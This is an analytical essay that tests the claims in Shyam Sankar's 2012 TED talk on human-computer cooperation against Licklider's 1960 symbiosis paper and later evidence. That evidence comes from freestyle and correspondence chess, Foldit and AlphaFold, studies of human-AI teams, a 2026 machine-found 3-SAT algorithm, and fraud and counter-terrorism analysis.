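# Shyam Sankar's 2012 TED talk on human-computer cooperation

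## The talk's argument and what it took from Licklider

Shyam Sankar gave the talk *The rise of human-computer cooperation* at TEDGlobal, a TED conference, in June 2012. He argued that people and computers solve hard problems best by sharing the work, and that computer science had instead spent fifty years trying to build machines that think alone. He took his model from a 1960 paper by J.C.R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later ran the computing office of ARPA, the US defence research agency. Licklider called the partnership between people and computers man-computer symbiosis.

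When he gave the talk, Sankar was a director at the data-analysis company Palantir Technologies, where he is now chief technology officer. TED's biography describes Palantir's product as software that helped police and corporations search giant, unrelated databases for clues. It credits the software with finding missing children, detecting bank fraud and uncovering the Shadow Network, a spy ring that had hacked the Dalai Lama's email. Software of this kind needs an investigator to operate it. A customer who believed that an algorithm could identify fraudsters unaided would have had little reason to buy it, so Sankar's praise of human analysts with good tools was also an argument for Palantir's product, although he never named the company on stage. His commercial interest is a reason to look closely at which parts of Licklider he used, though it does not make his argument wrong.

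### From the division of labour to friction

Sankar opened with two examples from chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary laptops won a freestyle tournament, in which entrants may use any mix of people and computers. He explained the amateurs' success by what people and computers each do well. People are creative, think in non-linear ways and keep revising their hypotheses, which Sankar thought "very difficult if possible at all for computers to do". But people are "terrible at scale, computation and volume", where computers excel. He argued that people should therefore set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers do the routine work that leads up to a decision.

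He therefore advised designing the person into the process from the start, by asking what the human will do as well as what the computer will do. He said that anyone who tries this will end up spending all their time on the interface, and in particular on removing friction, his word for whatever slows or distorts the exchange between a person and a computer. He went further and called friction "the decisive variable", more important to what the pair can achieve than the power of the person or the machine. On big data, he similarly wanted companies to ask what was worth computing, when most were asking how to store, search and process their records.

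Licklider had already imagined a case in which friction is clearly decisive. A commander trying to direct a battle with a 1960 computer formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for the computer. It takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints a 20-foot sheet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation. A computer twice as fast would save just under three minutes from a cycle of more than a week, and a cleverer commander would still have to wait for the printout.

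When the waiting is that long, almost any improvement to the exchange helps more than any improvement to the person or the machine. Once answers come back in seconds, there is little waiting left to remove, and the strength of the person and the machine starts to matter again. Sankar offered no way to measure friction apart from the outcome. He inferred that the amateurs had less of it because they won. His account of cause and effect is also loose. He called what Kasparov terms "process" a byproduct of friction, then immediately said that a better process reduces friction. The principle is sound advice for people who build software for analysts, but establishing it as a general law about human-machine teams would require measuring friction before looking at the results.

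### What Licklider proposed

The word "symbiosis" comes from biology, and Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, meant it fairly literally. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot eat without the tree and without which the tree cannot reproduce. He distinguished this from the "mechanically extended man", who supplies all the initiative and direction while his machines merely extend his arm or eye. He also distinguished it from systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, in which people did whatever the machine could not feasibly do. In a 1958 report, which the historian Chigusa Ishikawa Kita found in his archive, Licklider named the system he had in mind as SAGE, the US air-defence network. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, quotes his criticism that SAGE was too much a matter of "men aiding the machine".

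Licklider gave symbiosis two aims. The first was to involve computers while a person is still working out what the problem is. A computer in 1960 needed the whole problem in advance, with every alternative foreseen, and it stopped when something unforeseen happened. Licklider wanted a machine that would take part in trial and error, exposing flaws in the reasoning or unexpected turns in the solution along the way. The second aim was to let people and computers make decisions and control complex situations together in real time. The week-long exchange in the battle example was too slow for this.

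Licklider's evidence that this would help came from observing himself. He had found no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching, calculating, plotting graphs and telling an assistant how to plot them. What he chose to attempt also depended, "to an embarrassingly great extent", on whether the clerical work was feasible.

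One example is Licklider's comparison of six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise. Each experiment related intelligibility to the ratio of speech to noise, but no two experimenters had defined or measured that ratio in the same way, so the results could not be compared directly. Licklider spent several hours calculating to convert them to a common measure, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

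The 85 per cent also implies a limit on how much time a machine could save. A computer that did all the preparatory work instantly would leave Licklider with the other 15 per cent, so he could do the same thinking in less than a sixth of the time. To make him any faster, it would have to take over some of the thinking. The figure is weak evidence because it comes from one man, who admitted that the sample was inadequate and noticed early on that his main activity had become keeping records. He still stood by it decades later in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (Aspray and Norberg, 1988), where he said that the paper really rested on those measurements and gave another example. A student of his, Jerry Elkind, had plotted his experimental data on a hundred or so sheets of graph paper, and neither of them could see what was going on. It became obvious when they marked each data point with a heavy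 blob, laid the sheets out on the floor of a university building and looked down from a mezzanine.

Licklider based the paper's division of labour on such experiences. People would ask the questions, think of possible mechanisms, remember, for example, that somebody had done relevant work around 1947, define the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, redraw graphs on request and do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions. It could also make elementary evaluations of a proposed action when there was enough basis for formal statistics. Licklider also gave it some diagnosis and pattern-matching, though with "a clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

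Licklider also left people the job of handling very improbable situations, because the combined probability of many such situations can be large. If a system faces a hundred different mishaps, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on a given day, the chance of at least one that day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. No programmer of 1960 could write a routine for every such case, so a person had to handle those the program didn't cover. Sankar's adaptive adversary, the fraudster or terrorist who changes methods to escape detection, is a hostile version of the same problem. But Licklider gave the job to a person because the computer had "no mode or routine" for the circumstance, which is a limitation of machines that follow fixed programs.

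Much of the rest of the paper is about friction, though Licklider did not use the word. Computers were too fast and too expensive to serve one person at a time, so many users would have to share each machine, an arrangement known as time-sharing. People give each other goals, whereas a programmer had to give a computer every step, and Licklider thought this difference in language might be the most serious obstacle. He also complained that no computer display was nearly as convenient as a pencil and doodle pad. Sankar's emphasis on the interface is faithful to the paper, but the claim that the interface matters more than the power of either partner is his own.

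### Where "intelligence augmentation" comes from

Sankar told his audience that Licklider's idea was "perhaps better termed" intelligence augmentation, or IA, a mirror image of AI. He was open about renaming it. TED's biography was less careful and put "intelligence augmentation" in quotation marks as the name of Licklider's own approach, though the phrase appears nowhere in the 1960 paper.

The idea of amplifying or augmenting intelligence has sources besides Licklider. In 1956 the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote of "amplifying intelligence" in his *Introduction to Cybernetics*, which IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification* gives as one of the concept's roots. He also published a paper that year called "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier". Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, introduced the verb "augment". Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*,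 defined his title as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem and to understand it as their needs require. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, counted quicker and better comprehension among the gains. It is unclear who first put "intelligence" and "augmentation" together, but the phrase was in use by the mid-1990s as the title of a web page of reading notes, *Intelligence augmentation* (1994), which lists Ashby's paper.

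Licklider and Engelbart were allies, and by early 1963 Licklider's office was paying for Engelbart's research. Engelbart had asked for a local computer and an interactive workstation, but as a condition of the funding, Licklider required him to connect a display to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica instead. According to Kita, Engelbart later called that first year "very unproductive".

The new name shifts the meaning somewhat. Sankar summed up Licklider's message as taking a human and making her more capable, which sounds a good deal like the mechanically extended man that Licklider wanted to distinguish from symbiosis. The paper makes the two easy to confuse, since it leaves goals, criteria and evaluation to the person, much as the older systems did. But Licklider expected the computer to help formulate problems, and he thought that in many operations the two contributions would blend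 too completely to be neatly separated. In the talk, by contrast, the person supplies the insight and asks machines "to do things for them".

### An arrangement for an interim

Sankar took his list of human tasks almost word for word from the summary that opens Licklider's paper. The summary puts no time limit on this division of work between people and machines, so someone who read only the summary could think Licklider had described it as permanent.

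In the introduction to "Man-Computer Symbiosis", Licklider wrote that symbiosis is "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems". He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions that people then considered their own. He pointed out that a program by Herbert Gelernter was already proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, with similar errors. He conceded "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone. He offered this concession as a way to avoid an argument, but it is consistent with the rest of the passage. He expected symbiosis to last for "a fairly long interim", in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances.

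Licklider also estimated how long symbiosis would last. A study group working for the Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He put a time limit on even the most human of the tasks, writing that people would set the goals and supply the motivations "at least in the early years".

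Sankar mentioned none of this. He presented the limits of computers as lasting (they "don't detect novel patterns and new behaviors, but humans do") and ended by recommending the partnership for "this century's hardest problems". The dates did not contradict him in 2012. If the period of use began in 1965, as the estimate implied, it had lasted 47 years, well below the estimate's upper limit of 500.

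Licklider gave people certain jobs because they did them better than the machines he knew or expected soon. That reason no longer holds when the comparison changes, so a designer who follows him has to keep checking which jobs people still do better. If Licklider's interim is left out, "design the human into the process" becomes a permanent rule based on a comparison made at one time. Sankar's own principle of reducing friction then counts against his argument, because a system with no person in it has no friction between person and machine. The interface is justified only if the person contributes something the machine cannot, and that has to be established again for each task and each generation of machines.

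Sankar based his case for a lasting human role on what people can do. One could also defend that role on the grounds that somebody must answer for a decision, or that people should choose the goals however clever the machine is. Sankar came close to such an argument when he said that privacy and civil liberties "can't be swept aside", but he did not offer them as a reason for keeping a person in the process.

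### Licklider and Minsky

Sankar contrasted Licklider with Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, whose vision he called the dominant school of thought in computer science. The contrast has some historical basis. Kita traces "man-computer symbiosis" to Air Force committee discussions in 1958 and argues that Licklider used the phrase to oppose full automation, in which a machine would do the whole task, including making judgements. Licklider began his 1958 report with a parody in which the President presses a golden button and the computer announces that it is glad he asked. In 1961, when Air Force advisers were weighing symbiosis against artificial intelligence as a field to support, Licklider presented symbiosis as more practical but recommended that they fund both.

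The picture of two camps is misleading, however. Minsky attended Licklider's seminar at Harvard in the late 1940s, and the two often built electronic devices together for experiments on learning. Licklider later brought Minsky in as a consultant at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, the engineering firm where Licklider was working when he wrote the symbiosis paper. The paper itself refers to "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", which most naturally suggests that Licklider counted himself as one. Kita instead takes "other" to mean enthusiasts other than the researchers whose programs Licklider had just cited. How Licklider spent public money favours the first reading.

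Licklider directed ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office from 1962 to 1964. Four of the first nine organisations the office funded in 1963 received money for artificial intelligence. One was Minsky's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which was funded as part of a large computing programme called Project MAC. Licklider recalled in his interview with Aspray and Norberg that the programme had to include artificial intelligence. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts artificial intelligence's share at roughly one-third of an annual budget of $2.3 million, or about $770,000. An MIT student history, *A Marriage of Convenience* (2001) by Chiou, Music and colleagues, gives the same fraction. Minsky recalled that around 1963 a friend who had taught him at college went to Washington and decided to give him a million dollars a year. He did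 not name the friend, but the description fits Licklider.

Licklider, whom Sankar presented as the alternative to Minsky, was also one of Minsky's most important patrons. Licklider saw no inconsistency in this. He regarded artificial intelligence as one means to a better partnership between people and machines, and had written in a 1957 manuscript that coupling the two would be much easier if engineers could develop the machine "in part in man's image".

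Ivan Sutherland, the computer-graphics pioneer whom Licklider picked to succeed him at ARPA, raised a sharper objection to symbiosis. People were talking about a laboratory in which a mathematician could prove theorems with a computer's help. Sutherland replied that this semi-automated laboratory would be "useless" if somebody built a machine that proved new theorems by itself. He predicted that interest in systems in which people and machines work together would give way to interest in computers that sense and act on the world directly. Kita treats this as a break with Licklider. It was partly a break in their plans for the office, but their forecasts were closer than that suggests, because Sutherland placed the change in the distant future, as Licklider had in 1960.

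## Chess and protein folding, in 2012 and since

Sutherland's objection implies that a human partner stops being useful once a machine can do the whole job. In two of the talk's examples, freestyle chess and Foldit (a computer game about folding proteins), human-machine teams competed with machines working alone. The teams had the better results when Sankar spoke in 2012, but machines have since removed most of that advantage.

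### Three computers and a better process

Sankar's chess story follows an essay that Kasparov published in *The New York Review of Books* in February 2010. Deep Blue had beaten him in 1997 by examining 200 million moves a second, and he considered it about as intelligent as an alarm clock. He thought computers were good at what people do badly, and vice versa, so he proposed a match in which each player would have a computer at hand. He played this match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month earlier, but they drew 3–3 when each had a computer.

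Kasparov's explanation was that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, and he concluded that creativity and planning mattered even more. The explanation is plausible, because when both players get the same help with a skill, it matters less which of them is better at it. But ten games are too few to measure such an effect, and Kasparov found the format strange and the clock too fast for much consultation.

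The freestyle tournament followed in 2005 on Playchess.com. The prize money attracted several groups of grandmasters, each using several computers. Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a "relatively weak laptop". The winners, however, were two American amateurs using three computers. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at "coaching" the computers to look very deeply into particular positions. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

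Sankar's retelling differs from Kasparov's account in two ways. Sankar gave the amateurs "three relatively weak laptops", whereas Kasparov wrote only that they used three computers, and that the player who beat Hydra used a weak laptop. Kasparov did say that other entrants had more computing power than the winners, so the winners' equipment was modest by comparison, but his essay gives no reason to call it average. Sankar also replaced Kasparov's "better process" with friction as the deciding factor. These differ because a process includes choosing which positions to examine and when to distrust the computer's first answer, and the amateurs were unusually good at that. Sankar called them "average men", which is true of their chess but not of their skill with chess computers. Their win supports the value of expertise at least as much as the value of a smooth interface.

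Ozymandias (2019), in a history posted on a forum for computer-assisted players, counts eight tournaments like the one the amateurs won, held between May 2005 and April 2008 with $132,000 in prizes, and credits them with ending the belief that a grandmaster with good hardware was unbeatable. It is harder to establish whether the teams played better than computers alone. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, compared 850 performances from the eight tournaments with 849 by computers alone from the same years, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate them.

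Regan got different results from two measures. When he ranked the performances by how often they matched Stockfish's choice of move, freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places, where equal strength would have given them about 50. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams took slightly less than half. Matching Stockfish shows that a team played like a later, stronger program, which is impressive, but errors bear more directly on losing games. Stockfish also spent less time on each move than the players had. On this evidence, the teams were somewhere between level with the best programs and moderately ahead of them, though Kasparov's essay makes the teams of that period sound overwhelming.

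### When human help stopped winning games

The later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players may think about a move for days. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use computers, so every serious entrant is a human-machine team. Jon Edwards, an American who won the federation's 32nd world championship, has given the most detailed account of what the human contributes.

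Edwards's best example is a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards made a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight. Chess programs still rejected the move after days of analysis because they stopped searching lines that looked lost early on. Four moves later, however, White could sacrifice the bishop next to the black king and win. Edwards knew to look for the sacrifice because he had written a book about it. When he started the program from the position where the sacrifice was possible, its evaluation matched his. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he describes the program as a tool for testing such ideas and the person as their source.

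That was before programs built on neural networks, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, became standard. In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards wrote that "everything has changed" since. He thought the main hope left to people was to manoeuvre slowly towards a goal too distant for the program to detect. He tried this in the world final against Sergey Osipov. He took 37 moves to induce Black to advance one pawn where he wanted it, then found that the next step would need more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else, but the game was still drawn.

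The final began in 2020 with 17 players and 136 games. One player lost 13 of his 16 games, mostly by apparent forfeit. The other 120 games produced four wins, and The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counted only one of them as an ordinary win. Edwards finished with two wins and 14 draws and won the title on a tiebreak. One of his wins followed an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against the player who lost 13 games.

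According to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, the next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025 and produced 126 draws. The only ten wins were awarded because one player, the former world champion A.S. Dronov, died suddenly, and the ten players who received them shared the title. The organisers then could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final and started it with 15.

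So human ideas were still winning games at this level in 2017 but had almost stopped doing so by the early 2020s. The draws don't prove that the person contributes nothing, because no program played in these finals without a person. Edwards says that people who think they could draw by running Stockfish on a laptop should try it. Chess may also simply be a draw when neither side errs, in which case even a better partnership could only draw against error-free play. Organisers of tournaments between programs already start games from unbalanced positions to avoid too many draws.

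Edwards partly supports Sankar. He regards an effective interface between human reasoning and computing as his contribution to the game. But he also ran two servers that could evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he blamed the Russian players' poor showing at the correspondence Olympiad primarily on sanctions that denied them powerful computers. If he is right, computing power decided results among players who all knew how to use a computer, which is hard to reconcile with Sankar's claim that friction matters more.

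### What Foldit's players could see

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The natural shape is almost always the one with the lowest energy, so in principle a computer can search for it. The search is hard in practice because even a small protein can bend and twist in about a thousand independent ways. Rosetta, a program developed at the University of Washington, searched by randomly changing the shape, improving the result by calculation, and accepting or rejecting it largely according to its energy.

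Foldit's creators, also at the University of Washington, replaced the random part with people. Players saw the protein on screen and could pull on it, rotate sections, attach virtual rubber bands or freeze parts in place. They could also run Rosetta's own routines, called "shake", "wiggle" and "rebuild" in the game, to pack side chains, lower the structure's energy or replace a fragment. A player's score rose as the energy fell. Colours and symbols marked atoms that were too close together and exposed parts that should have been buried inside the protein. Sankar recommended this division of labour between people and software, and the designers spent much of their effort on the interface.

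Sankar said that the approach "beat supercomputers 50 percent of the time and tied 30 percent". The figures come from ten puzzles whose answers were not yet public. The best-scoring player did better than Rosetta on five and about equally well on three. Rosetta came closer on the other two, but its answers were still basically wrong. Each comparison was between the best of many player entries and one automated procedure, called "rebuild and refine". Ignoring ties, five wins to two is also weak evidence that the players were better, because seven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 45 per cent of the time.

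The individual puzzles are better evidence, because they show why the players won. In puzzle 986875 the protein had 99 amino acids, and the starting model had two neighbouring strands swapped. The best player's model ended with an error of 1.4 ångströms, against 4.5 for Rosetta. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the error is a kind of average distance between the model's backbone atoms and their true positions. To put the strands in the right places, a player had to unravel part of the structure, which raised its energy and so lowered the score. Players who understood what was wrong accepted the worse score because they expected a better one once the strands were in place. Rosetta happened to generate some partly corrected shapes but discarded them for their high energy, and its final model was less accurate than the one it started with.

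Edwards made the same kind of contribution against Lobanov. In both cases the program abandoned a good sequence of moves because the intermediate steps looked bad, and a person who could see where they led kept going. This is a real human strength, but it also depends on a specific weakness in how those programs searched. Few people had it, since only 8 per cent of Foldit's players managed to swap the strands correctly.

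Players also struggled when they started from an unfolded chain. Foldit's tools could produce the right shape from there, but players had trouble finding the steps without a partly correct structure to look at. They were good at repairing a model that a computer had already made roughly right. Scientific American's *Human Number Crunchers* nevertheless presented Foldit as proof that human intuition could outperform algorithms on complex scientific problems, much as Sankar did.

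His other Foldit example holds up better. He said that three players had solved, in days, the structure of a protease that had "eluded determination for over 10 years". A protease is an enzyme that cuts proteins, and this one belongs to the Mason-Pfizer monkey virus, which causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Khatib and colleagues already had X-ray measurements of the crystallised enzyme, but they needed an approximate starting model to interpret them, and every model they had tried had failed. Foldit players produced a model good enough for the scientists to determine the structure from the X-ray data (*Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players*, 2011). Sankar's account was substantially right, except that he began by calling it the structure of the virus and left out the crystallographers' part. The established automated methods had failed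 too, so the result doesn't depend on a comparison with one Rosetta procedure.

### AlphaFold and the end of the advantage

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, took over the task of predicting protein shapes less than a decade after the talk. Its second version entered the field's regular blind competition in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. The program learned from the many structures that experimenters had already determined. It also compares each protein with its relatives in other species, since two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often neighbours in the folded shape.

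AlphaFold can predict a structure without starting from a roughly correct fold, the task Foldit's players found hardest. It also does not have to work through a series of high-energy shapes to get from a wrong fold to the right one, a process in which players' foresight had helped. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, far more than players could have attempted. AlphaFold is less reliable for proteins that have no fixed shape or that move between several, but players can seldom solve this by adjusting a model by hand.

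Foldit survived by expanding its task, and its players now also design proteins that do not exist in nature. *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick et al., 2019) reports that 56 of the 146 player designs made in the laboratory folded into stable structures. Foldit has since given players access to AlphaFold so that they can check whether a designed sequence is likely to fold as intended. Players still propose the shapes, but AlphaFold now does some of the judging that Sankar assigned to people.

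### Do teams beat their better member?

Sankar picked the chess and Foldit cases because the teams had won. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the general pattern by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper compared the combination with whichever had done better alone.

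On average the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than people alone, so the AI was helping them, but people often did not improve on the AI's results. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The losses came mainly in tasks that required choosing between options. Tasks that involved creating something showed a small average gain, but they supplied only about a tenth of the results, and the gain could have been due to chance.

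Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI alone with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. The people would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, but they couldn't tell when their own was worse. In the other, people classifying images of birds scored 81 per cent alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. These people knew enough to tell which of the AI's answers to reject, as Edwards and the best Foldit players did.

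The meta-analysis covers systems that are now old, many of them simple classifiers, and later experiments with language models have given mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult cases to manage. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, but GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

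Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, found a much larger loss with members of the public. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working directly from the descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People consulting the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often left out important details and did not always accept a model's correct suggestions.

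This is the best modern evidence for Sankar's point about friction, since the model had the knowledge but most of it was lost in the exchange. It also shows that the point applies when a person has information the machine needs. A consultation has to include the patient, because only the patient knows the symptoms. In such cases, a better interface could help far more than a better model. In chess or protein structure prediction, the machine can have all the information from the start.

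### Hypotheses without a person

Sankar doubted that computers could form hypotheses. Mathematics is a demanding test of whether they can, and in October 2026 a machine passed that test on a problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

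Much cleverer methods existed, but they all took exponential time. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes the hypothesis as the claim that no method can solve the worst case any faster. More exactly, it held that the time for 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed fraction of *n*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as the problem grows. The method also counts the satisfying assignments, which is a harder task.

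Anthropic reports that an internal research version of its Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens (short pieces of text a model produces) and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The proof exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but according to the paper's web page, humans understand only "some parts" of it. Anthropic adds that OpenAI reported a similar result at about the same time, from an internal model working independently.

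A machine here did one of the jobs that Sankar reserved for people, forming hypotheses, if that is the right word for the ideas behind a new algorithm. A machine could also do another, judging the result, by checking the proof, and the problem already contained the criterion. The remaining job is choosing the goal. Anthropic doesn't say who chose 3-SAT, but people had formulated the hypothesis some 25 years earlier and made it important by basing much other work on it.

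Some mathematicians think this remaining job is the essential one. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that people will still be needed "to formulate and prioritize questions" even if their help with proofs no longer makes much difference. They immediately concede that AI may become better at this too. If people are needed because they are better at choosing questions, they could stop being needed, as happened in chess.

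*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) avoids that difficulty by denying that there is a contest. Braverman points out that most theorems have no practical use and matter only because people value them. A machine may propose excellent questions, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*". This argument is stronger than the one from ability because no improvement in AI could refute it. But it supports much less of the partnership than Sankar wanted. A community could decide which questions it cared about and leave every proof to machines, and then nobody would need an interface for working on hypotheses with them.

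Braverman does want people to keep doing mathematics, partly because he thinks a community can judge what is worth pursuing only if many of its members do the work. In 2012, by contrast, Sankar wanted people in the process because they improved the answer.

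## Fraud, terrorism, Haiti and the 9/11 memorial

The talk's other examples come from fraud detection, counter-terrorism, disaster relief and design. Nobody staged a contest against a machine in any of these fields, so the examples can show that people with good software did useful work, but not that full automation would have done worse.

### Criminals who change their methods

Sankar said that PayPal's biggest problem as a young company was keeping organised crime from stealing the money it moved. He argued that computers can learn to recognise fraud from patterns, but not from "patterns they've never seen before", and professional criminals keep inventing new ones. Software alone could catch all but the cleverest fraudsters, but success depended on catching them too. He called such opponents adaptive adversaries and included terrorists among them.

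Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, described PayPal's system in his book *Zero to One* (2014). In 2000 the company was losing more than $10 million a month to card fraud. Its engineers first wrote software to find and cancel bogus transactions automatically, but the thieves noticed within an hour or two and changed their tactics. Human analysts were harder to fool, so the engineers rewrote the program to flag the most suspicious transactions and let people decide which were fraudulent. They called it Igor, after a Russian fraudster who had taunted them.

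Thiel credits Igor with PayPal's first quarterly profit, in early 2002. He had a stake in the story because Palantir later sold the same approach to governments. PayPal's business was also changing in other ways at the time. Still, his account gives the argument concrete support. Thieves can keep testing a fixed rule until they find a way round it, but this is harder with an analyst who looks at each case afresh.

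Sankar's claim about unseen patterns is true of classifiers but not of anomaly detectors. A classifier is trained on past transactions that people have labelled honest or fraudulent, and it may classify a new kind of fraud as honest. An anomaly detector is trained on normal activity and flags departures from it, so it needs no earlier example of the fraud. If a customer who usually buys groceries in one city suddenly sends four large payments abroad at night, the program can flag them even if no thief has ever used that method. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a model for detecting computer intruders this way in 1987, 25 years before the talk.

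But most payments that look unusual are honest. Suppose that 1,000 of a million payments are fraudulent, and that a program flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so only about one alert in 12 is right. PayPal's analysts sorted such alerts. The cleverest thieves also make their payments look ordinary, so an anomaly detector misses them. Analysts may miss them too, unless they can find out something that isn't in the payment data, for example by telephoning the customer.

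Payment companies now also leave much of the sorting to software. A shop needs an answer about a card within seconds, too quickly for an analyst to review every payment, so a program scores each one and people investigate a small share, often afterwards. When customers report charges they did not make, the company can use the reports to retrain the program. Customers' complaints and investigators' hunches still reveal new frauds, but people mostly no longer decide on individual payments. Adversaries who adapt are a reason to retrain programs quickly as well as to employ analysts.

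Sankar said there is no "Find Terrorist" button, and a better argument for this than his own is that terrorists are far rarer than fraudsters. If a country of 300 million people contained 300 terrorists, a program that caught all of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would produce about 300,000 false suspects, even if it were excellent at detecting new behaviour. Analysts who searched the whole population would have the same problem, but they usually start from a lead. The CIA found Osama bin Laden in 2011 by identifying one of his couriers and tracing him to a compound in Pakistan. Sankar was right that bin Laden was "not caught by artificial intelligence", although no AI system of the time could have attempted the whole search. He credited people working with "various technologies" but did not say what the technologies contributed.

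### Al-Qaeda's personnel forms

Sankar says much more about a raid near Sinjar, an Iraqi town close to the Syrian border. In autumn 2007 coalition forces found personnel forms there that al-Qaeda had kept on foreign fighters arriving from Syria. The forms recorded details such as a fighter's home town, recruiter and route, and the "work" he would do in Iraq. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research group at the US military academy at West Point, received about 700 of them that November. Felter and Fishman published a first analysis, *Al-Qa'ida's Foreign Fighters in Iraq* (2007), within weeks. The center's *Bombers, Bank Accounts, and Bleedout* followed in July 2008 with corrected data.

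| | The talk | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libyans among the fighters | 20% | 18.8% (112 of 595) | 19.2% (111 of 576) |
| Libyans from one town, Darnah | 50% | 60.2% (53 of 88 who named a home town) | 58.4% |
| Earlier estimates of the Libyan share | 3% | 4% or less | 4% or less |
| Fighters down for suicide missions | "The vast majority" | 56.3% of 389 who listed a role | 56.4% of 376 who listed a role |

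The talk's Libyan figures are roughly right. About half of the Libyans came from Darnah if all 112 are counted, including the 24 who named no home town. The high share of Libyans was a surprise, because in April 2008 only nine of the 251 foreigners in Camp Bucca, the main US prison for such fighters, were Libyan. The Combating Terrorism Center suggested that some of the prisoners had been there for years, since before the Libyans came, and that Libyans were more likely to die in suicide attacks than to be imprisoned. Neither set of data is a random sample of the foreigners who fought in Iraq.

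"The vast majority" is an exaggeration. Many forms gave no role, and Felter and Fishman warned that the entry might record an assignment rather than the fighter's own wish. Among fighters with a stated role, the phrase does fit the Libyans, 85 per cent of whom were listed for suicide missions, and the Moroccans, at 92 per cent. The figure was about half for Saudis and 14 per cent for Algerians.

For its second report, the centre applied the 56.4 per cent to all 590 fighters on file, which gave about 333 intended bombers. It estimated that the 394 suicide attacks in Iraq over the same period had needed about 433 bombers, so roughly three-quarters of them would have been fighters listed in the Sinjar files. This assumes that everyone carried out the mission on his form. Al-Qaeda made some recruits sign contracts promising to do so, which suggests that many were reluctant.

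Sankar was least careful about cause and effect. He said that Abu Yahya al-Libi, a senior Libyan cleric, gave a speech in March 2007, "after which there was a surge" of Libyan fighters. Felter and Fishman had arrival dates for only 39 Libyans, and thought that the arrival of 30 of them between May and July 2007 "may indicate" a surge. The second report is more definite about the surge itself. Libyans made up 8 per cent of the fighters with recorded arrivals from August 2006 to March 2007 (nine of 111) and 32 per cent of those who came between then and August 2007 (28 of 88).

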